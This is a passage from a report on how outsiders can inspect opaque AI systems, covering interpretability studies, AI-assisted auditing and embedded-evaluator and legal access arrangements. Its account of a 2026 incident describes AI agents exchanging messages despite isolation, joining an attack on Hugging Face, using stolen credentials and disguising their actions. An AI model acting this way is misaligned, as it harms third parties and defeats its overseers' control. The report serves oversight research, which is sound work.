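With $p$ at one third, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of five reviewers finds the flaw. However, reviewers with similar training may all miss the same kind of flaw, and then five are little better than one. In that case, using a different method may help more than adding another reviewer. In a separate study of nine programs written to the same specification, the dissertation's author found that manual review and black-box attacks complemented each other.

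### Misreading the tools

Good tools do not help much if people misread their output. In 2020 Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had a generalized additive model, which calculates a score from separate functions of each input:

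$$s = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{education}) + \dots$$

Each function can be drawn as a curve, so a user can see how the score changes with age. The other five had a model made of many decision trees and a tool called SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Suppose the data contains 2,400 high earners and 250 people aged 38, of whom 75 are high earners. Changing the age of 240 high earners to 38 raises the proportion of high earners at that age from 30 percent to about 64 percent. The age curve then has a spike at 38 that doesn't reflect real earnings.

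Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong with the age data. One saw the spike, couldn't explain it, and decided that it made sense anyway. Ten realized that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work on current data, but only one noticed that the data used three different labels for federal employees. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues that the researchers asked about, even though they got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

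Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. More experienced participants were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

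The participants in the first study had only a printed tutorial and a short session with one tool, so regular users would probably do better. But a curve of income against age is much easier to read than the output of a sparse autoencoder, whose features may not be real.

### When no single expert understands the system

Some systems need several kinds of expert, and Imbert points out that each member of such a group may understand only one part. This is similar to global opacity, an idea Beisbart takes from Imbert, where one person could understand any single computation in a simulation but not all of them together.

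Suppose a climate model predicts an implausible rise in sea level. The oceanographer and the atmospheric physicist can each defend their own equations, and the programmer can show that the code solves them correctly. The fault may lie in how the model passes heat from the air to the water, which each of them assumed someone else had checked. Six specialties make 15 pairs whose assumptions could conflict. Something similar happened in the Toyota investigation, where NASA's software analysis relied on a mistaken belief about the car's memory chips.

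The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht distinguishes two ways scientists depend on their colleagues. A scientist depends "opaquely" on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to judge his work, and "translucently" if she could judge it but relies on him anyway. A team of inspectors can make more of its dependence translucent by including people who know two of the fields involved, and by asking each specialist to write down what she assumes about the others' parts. Otherwise the team may have an expert for every component and still miss a fault in how two components interact.

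### Public code with few readers

Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, a free program that many websites use to encrypt their connections. In April 2014 its developers announced a serious flaw, known as Heartbleed, that had been in released versions for about two years. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently.

The faulty code let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to return. The request included the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check this against the real length. If the message was one byte long but the stated length was about 64,000, OpenSSL would send back about that many bytes of whatever was next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. The mistake is easy to understand once someone points it out, but the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the code before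 adding it missed it.

Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote after the discovery of the Heartbleed bug that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had only one person working on it full time. OpenSSL had several hundred thousand lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read 400,000 lines once. Millions of people depended on the code, but very few had both the skill to review it and a reason to spend time on it.

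Tools had not made up for the shortage. Coverity, one of the static analysers that NASA used on Toyota's code, did not flag Heartbleed. Its engineers then noticed that OpenSSL rearranged the bytes of the stated length, which programs often do with numbers that arrive over a network. After they changed the analyser to treat such numbers as untrusted, it flagged the flaw, and anyone with the tool could use their idea about where to look.

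Public bodies that inspect AI also need people with rare skills. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office said it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and policy specialists, and Britain's AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. These totals do not show how many staff could examine a model's activations or read an agent's code. Both bodies also do other work and have to consider models from many companies.

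### AI help for people who read binaries

Language models can reduce this shortage by helping less experienced people. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two binaries, one with a language model built into their decompiler and one without. The researchers scored each person's understanding of the program from their written explanation, and divided the score by the time taken.

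With the language model, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98 percent, matching the experts', while the experts gained little. People using the model identified standard algorithms up to 2.4 times as fast. They also recovered at least 66 percent more of the names, comments and other details lost in compilation, though most of these were unhelpful. The model sometimes invented security flaws, which led some experts to do worse.

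A novice can match an expert's rate while understanding less. A novice who earns four of seven points in 80 minutes would double her rate by earning the same four points in 40 minutes, but she still wouldn't understand the other three. Participants also classified themselves as novices or experts, and the researchers recruited them mainly through personal and professional contacts. The results support the claim that AI help makes beginners faster more strongly than the claim that it removes the need for experts.

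### AI agents that work alone

Doria and colleagues then gave the same two binaries to AI agents working without human help. They tested nine models, five times on each binary, with the same decompiler and the same seven points of understanding. To see whether an agent was about as good as the best-performing people, they used a non-inferiority test. If $D$ is the agent's true average score minus the people's, the test asks whether the results rule out

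$$D \le -1.$$

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed this test on both binaries. The other six models were less consistent. An agent could pass even if its true average was slightly lower than the people's. Each point is a seventh of the total, and a lost point could be the one about the security flaw. The result still suggests that an organization with no reverse engineers could now learn a great deal about a small program.

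The weaker models had trouble finding the right code as well as understanding it. Their scores rose much more when the researchers gave them the whole decompiled program at once, so that they didn't have to decide where to look, than when they could read the original source code only piece by piece through the usual tools.

The strongest agents understood as much as the best people but worked very differently. They jumped around the binary, retrieved large amounts of code and rarely went back to it. Doria and colleagues call this "greedy fetching". It works as long as the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Of 4,000 real binaries, between 1.9 and 39.1 percent, depending on the group of programs, had decompiled code too long for a million-token window. Disassembled code took up about twice as much space. For large programs, an agent would have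 to choose what to read and keep notes, as people do.

### Searching open-source code for flaws

Other AI systems have searched much larger programs for security flaws. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help to find and repair flaws planted in open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems searched about 54 million lines of code, which one person reading 200 lines an hour and working full time would need about 135 years to read.

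In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers released fixes for 12 flaws, and AISLE, a company that searches code with AI, said it had discovered all of them. Some dated from the 1990s, so they had remained in the code through the years after Heartbleed, when OpenSSL had more money and many more people examined its code.

In the same month, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. They had received too many worthless reports, many written with AI. If a maintainer needs an hour to dismiss a false report, 40 of them take up a working week, however little effort went into writing them. AI can reduce the work of finding flaws while increasing the work of checking reports, which often falls to volunteers.

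### AI agents that audit models

AuditBench, the set of models with planted behaviours, tests whether an AI agent can do the same kind of work on neural networks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that gave good evidence in separate tests did not help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. The main reasons they give are that the agent underused a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence it saw into a hypothesis. The data scientists in Kaur's study had similar trouble when they saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it.

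Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. With one that alters the model's activations to try to make it more honest, the rate fell to 22.3 percent, from 35.5 percent with chat alone. In another test, the agent could read 50 conversations between the model and Petri, an automatic auditing program. It then identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the conversations. But for models with a planted behaviour about animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Petri started from a standard list of scenarios, many of them about sabotage, so its conversations were more useful for some behaviours than for others.

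The success rates also make the agent sound more useful than it would be to someone who did not know the answer. A run counted as a success if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right. With the best tool, 58 percent of runs succeeded, so if each successful run contained exactly one correct guess, fewer than 6 percent of the guesses were correct. A human auditor would have to investigate the rest. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not show what the agent would report about a model without one. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could write only 25,000 tokens before it had to start guessing, so a stronger model with a higher limit might do better.

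### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

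OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Three people who each read one message or file a minute, eight hours a day, would need 49 days to read the posts. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all.

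The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process 2.6 billion tokens in less than seven minutes. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check carefully.

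The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers, whose help they needed because the messages were hard to understand without context. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis agent described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read the material in the time available.

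The investigators used ordinary methods to check some of the evidence. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so they estimated the times and compared 20 of the estimates with exact times from OpenAI. They also chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they had records of a little over 90 percent of that activity.

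In at least 96 transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions as something else. The cases that METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, and the search program had missed some known examples. The investigators also did not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They could not run new tests on the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down.

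They had also agreed with OpenAI to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not have answered either question with more reading time, since both probably require experiments or training records. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

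### How to check an opaque inspector

Nobody can fully explain how GPT-5.6 Sol arrives at its conclusions, so using it to explain other agents could replace one opaque system with another. That depends largely on whether people can check its findings without relying on it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system could prove that a flaw existed by supplying an input that triggered it. Anyone can run such an input and confirm the flaw without knowing how the system found it, so the program becomes less opaque even if the AI remains opaque.

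A claim about why hundreds of agents joined an attack has no such test. Investigators can check that a quotation is genuine, but they can't easily tell whether it is typical, because the analysis agents chose which passages to show them. They can partly address this by choosing passages at random themselves. If they check 100 randomly selected findings and all are correct, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the findings are wrong. This doesn't reveal what the analysis agents failed to report, so investigators also need to sample the original records.

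Asking a second AI to check the first may not help if both make the same mistakes. METR had another analysis agent review the account of the stolen credentials. The agent suggested that the account overstated how serious the behaviour was, when the account had actually understated it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the same faults.

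Comparing an AI's judgements with experts' judgements is more informative. Doria and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade 630 explanations written by agents, making 4,410 separate judgements. They first tested it on 96 human-written explanations that experts had already graded. Its confident judgements that an explanation contained a point were right about 96 percent of the time. They also had people check 200 of its judgements about the agents' work. Experts were still needed, but for a few hundred judgements instead of several thousand.

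It is harder to check a report that an AI found nothing. An inspector can plant known problems and see how many the AI finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 natural ones, and natural flaws are equally easy to find, the program originally had about

$$30\times\frac{20}{15}=40$$

natural flaws, of which 10 remain.

AuditBench shows that such an estimate can be badly wrong. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations, the overall average implies a success rate of about 31 percent. An auditor who had tested the agent only on the first group would estimate a miss rate of about 15 percent, far below the roughly 69 percent for the second group.

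## Arrangements that give outsiders the means to inspect

AuditBench was possible because Meta had published the weights of a model, which other people could then copy and alter. An outsider who wants to inspect the internals of Claude or GPT-6 Astra needs the company's consent or a law that compels access. Five arrangements supply some of what outsiders lack, and the table shows what outsiders must still get elsewhere under each one.

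| Arrangement | Tools | Computing | Access | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Some, such as OLMoTrace | Inspector's own | Weights, training data, code and saved stages of training | Inspector's own |
| Remote access to internals | Software for reading and changing activations | Shared machines | Internals of the models on offer, usually without their training data | Inspector's own |
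| Evaluators inside a company | Their own and the company's | The company's | Whatever the company agrees to, including unreleased models and staff | A few specialists |
| Legal powers | None | None | Whatever the law compels | Officials or experts they appoint |
| Public computing | Standard software | Yes | None to closed models | Some technical support |

### Full open release

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can use the checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. If a model fails a grammar test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, they can search the text it processed in between. The research group EleutherAI made its Pythia models for this kind of study. It saved 154 checkpoints of each model and trained all sizes on the data in the same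 order. Duan and colleagues used Pythia models to check their membership tests.

Nobody has to approve these studies, and anyone can repeat them. But an open release leaves the inspector to find her own computing and expertise. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion weights, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token. One pass through its 4.6 trillion tokens therefore takes

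$$6\times(3.2\times10^{10})\times(4.6\times10^{12})\approx8.8\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}.$$

The novelist could find her page in the data within seconds, but she could not afford to retrain the model without it. Retraining would take more than 17 years on four accelerators, each sustaining $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second.

A developer also can't take back an open release. If the data contains someone's home address, everyone who downloaded the data has that address. Anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Companies with the most capable models treat their data and methods as trade secrets, so outsiders know most about models that are less capable than the ones they worry about.

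### Remote access to a model's internals

The National Deep Inference Facility, led by Northeastern University with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers experiment on large open models without owning the hardware. Researchers use a free library, NNsight, to write ordinary code that specifies which activations to read or change. The library turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to a server that already has the model in memory. The server carries out the operations as it runs the model and returns only the results they requested.

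Sharing a model greatly reduces the hardware that researchers need. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models the facility has offered, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so holding it in memory requires 11 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Twenty research groups would need 220 accelerators to run their own copies, but only 11 if they took turns on one copy.

The results can be small too. The model's residual stream has 16,384 activations per token, so a researcher building a probe from 5,000 examples would download about 164 megabytes from one layer. To train an autoencoder on a billion tokens, she would need 33 terabytes, which would take three days to download at a gigabit per second, so it would make more sense to train it where the model is.

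The facility mainly addresses outsiders' lack of computing power. It can offer only models whose weights it has, and their developers have usually kept the training data secret. A company could offer the same service for a closed model on its own servers, but it would have to decide which activations outsiders may take away.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release, but a company may use a dangerous model internally long before then. The risk also depends on the company's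 monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to the model.

Anthropic announced the first evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and admitted that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, people familiar with later negotiations over publication said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

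Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said on 15 October that METR, an outside evaluator, had gained access to the company's internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

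Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, they investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval. The highest level, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV says Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterward.

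OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will have checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring data from that run. The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and records like these could help answer such questions.

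The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The six-week pilot, due to begin in early December, covers a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which an insider's view is most valuable. However, it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

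Conversations with staff are restricted too. If an engineer informally tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

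Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

### What deep access has delivered so far

METR's embedded team has only just started, so the best evidence comes from earlier reviews in which METR saw private material. In May, METR (2026) judged that the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

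METR did a larger review in the autumn, studying internal data and interviewing employees over about 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Some of the other evidence was weaker, such as informal polls in which staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

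Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. The public version of the August risk report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would have thought the company was further from two than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

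Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. The assessment made the question less opaque to other outsiders only to the extent that they trust METR.

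Publication rights also affect which reviews people see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions. But if a company can block reviews and nobody is allowed to report it, the published reviews will make the company look better than the full set would.

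### Legal powers to inspect

Officials with legal powers can inspect a model without the developer's invitation. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

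That passage of the Act does not mention weights or activations, and though the phrase seems broad enough to cover them, a company might dispute this. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. An evaluator inside a company has no comparable power and can only report that the company refused.

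Officials also have to understand the documents they receive. If the Commission asked how a model came to deceive its users, it might receive training logs that only a few specialists could interpret. Article 92 lets it bring in such specialists, but many already work for developers or the small groups that evaluate them.

Academic researchers can get access under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover AI developers as such. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for private data that would help people understand risks such as harm to children. For example, they could ask which videos a platform recommended to teenagers, information that public posts would not show. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests,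 disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

The platform has 15 days to request a change. It may argue that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose an alternative. Article 40 also entitles researchers to use data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

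The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits of AI developers, but once a year may be too infrequent for them. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An auditor who came every January would have had to reconstruct most of that work from records. Continuous access would avoid this, as would requiring developers to keep checkpoints and logs until the next audit.

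AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. A register would make auditors easier to find and hold responsible, although enrolment does not show that an auditor can read a model's activations. The state can also use the courts, since parties to a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal records, but only after the suspected harm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

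Rost compares two American examples from outside frontier AI. The first is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it even though the court could not verify its secret method. The court required written warnings and forbade judges to base a sentence on the score alone. A statistician could have assessed the method if the company had disclosed it. The second example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires evidence before a company may sell an AI medical device, collects reports of harm afterward and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 such devices. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, but none of those devices used generative AI, and most were narrow programs that FDA reviewers could still evaluate.

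### Public computing

Governments also pay for computers that researchers can use. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource, through which researchers can apply for time on government and donated commercial systems. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, in 2025. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed that year, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

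Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 22 of them, or 0.4 percent of the machine, could hold the full Mistral Large 4. A university group with four GPUs could use such a system to run probes and interventions that it could never run on its own hardware. But repeating the model's training without one book would, on similar chips, take up nearly three quarters of the machine for two months.

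More public computing does little for someone who has no model weights to run, so it helps most when combined with open release or remote access. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that any serious check on algorithmic power requires wider access to analytical tools. Public computing programmes provide some of those tools, but they usually give computing time to people who already know how to write a technical proposal.

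### Theft and trade secrets

A company cannot recall stolen weights. Whoever has them can run the model without monitoring, and every organization that receives a copy is another place to steal them from. Small evaluators are tempting targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

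Outsiders can work out parts of a model by querying it repeatedly, even if they don't have a copy of it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. An interface that returned activations would reveal more.

These are good reasons not to send weights to every auditor, but weaker reasons to refuse access on the company's own premises, where evaluators use its computers and take away only what it clears. Barr's team read Toyota's source code in a secure room, and the embedded programmes work similarly. Staged access reduces the risk further, because evaluators can start with a narrow question and get more access once they have shown they handle information safely.

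A secure site creates a different problem, because the company can see what the evaluators do. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work. An evaluator who suspects that a manager hid a failed test would find it hard to investigate with the manager's colleague watching.

The trade-secret objection is harder to answer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

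The best reason for publishing anyway, given by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator has to judge from ambiguous evidence, and other researchers can't improve the methods if they never see that evidence. People can rely on a financial auditor's verdict without seeing every receipt because she compares the accounts with settled rules.

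Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, such as "the monitors cover all internal use", which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This would work for a claim about monitors, which a complete list of systems would settle. It would help less with METR's question about acceleration, because METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret the same data. For such evidence, a reasonable compromise would be to give the full report to a public regulator immediately and publish more of it later, once the methods it describes have lost their commercial value.

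### Privacy and secure data rooms

Training data and conversation logs contain medical details, private letters and other material that people never agreed to show an auditor, and removing names is often not enough to protect those people. This is a strong reason not to publish the data and a fair reason not to give inspectors unlimited access to it.

Many statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse census and tax records in a secure facility, where staff check the results before releasing them. The EU's rules for platform data also allow for such secure environments. An inspector could use one to count the medical records in an AI model's training set without taking any away.

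However, the usual safeguards can block some legitimate questions. Agencies often withhold counts below a threshold such as ten so that nobody can single out one person. This rule would keep a patient from learning whether a model was trained on her own record, because the count would be at most one. She would need a separate procedure that confirmed her identity and then searched only for her record.

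### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or 22 times the National Deep Inference Facility's entire grant. Universities and charities can't match that, so deep inspection of the largest models tends to depend on the companies that build them.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Accenture is honest, these ties could give it a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

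METR says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for such work, and Transluce is accepting none for its pilot. Both still depend on the companies for access and free use of models, and a company may not invite back an evaluator whose report embarrasses it. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show that evaluators can resist this pressure, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

Another worry is that the evaluation team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

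Public funding would help with both problems if somebody other than the company also chose the evaluators. The money could still come from the industry. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision, capped at 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, but have no say in which officials it employs. The Act's private auditors are more like the AI evaluators, because the platforms choose and pay them. The Act therefore bars auditors who have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. One drawback of public funding is that a government that wants its AI companies to beat their rivals may also prefer not to hear bad news about them.

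### Legal protection for researchers

An outsider with good tools may still fear a lawsuit. American copyright law forbids people to break the digital locks on software, though the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In July 2015 the EPA opposed an exemption for car software because it thought owners would tamper with emission controls. Two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of hiding code in its cars' software to cheat emissions tests. That October the Librarian granted an exemption for good-faith security research on vehicles, but delayed its start by a year.

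Researchers asked for a similar exemption in 2024 to test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the obstacles had other causes, such as companies suspending the accounts of people who broke their terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) had proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Such a promise is easy for companies to make and helps anyone with black-box access, but it doesn't include access to the weights. A law would protect researchers better, because a company could withdraw its promise or decide for itself what counts as good faith.

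Employees who help evaluators need protection too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people within the company who can act on the report. It does not list private evaluators among those recipients, even those the company has invited in.
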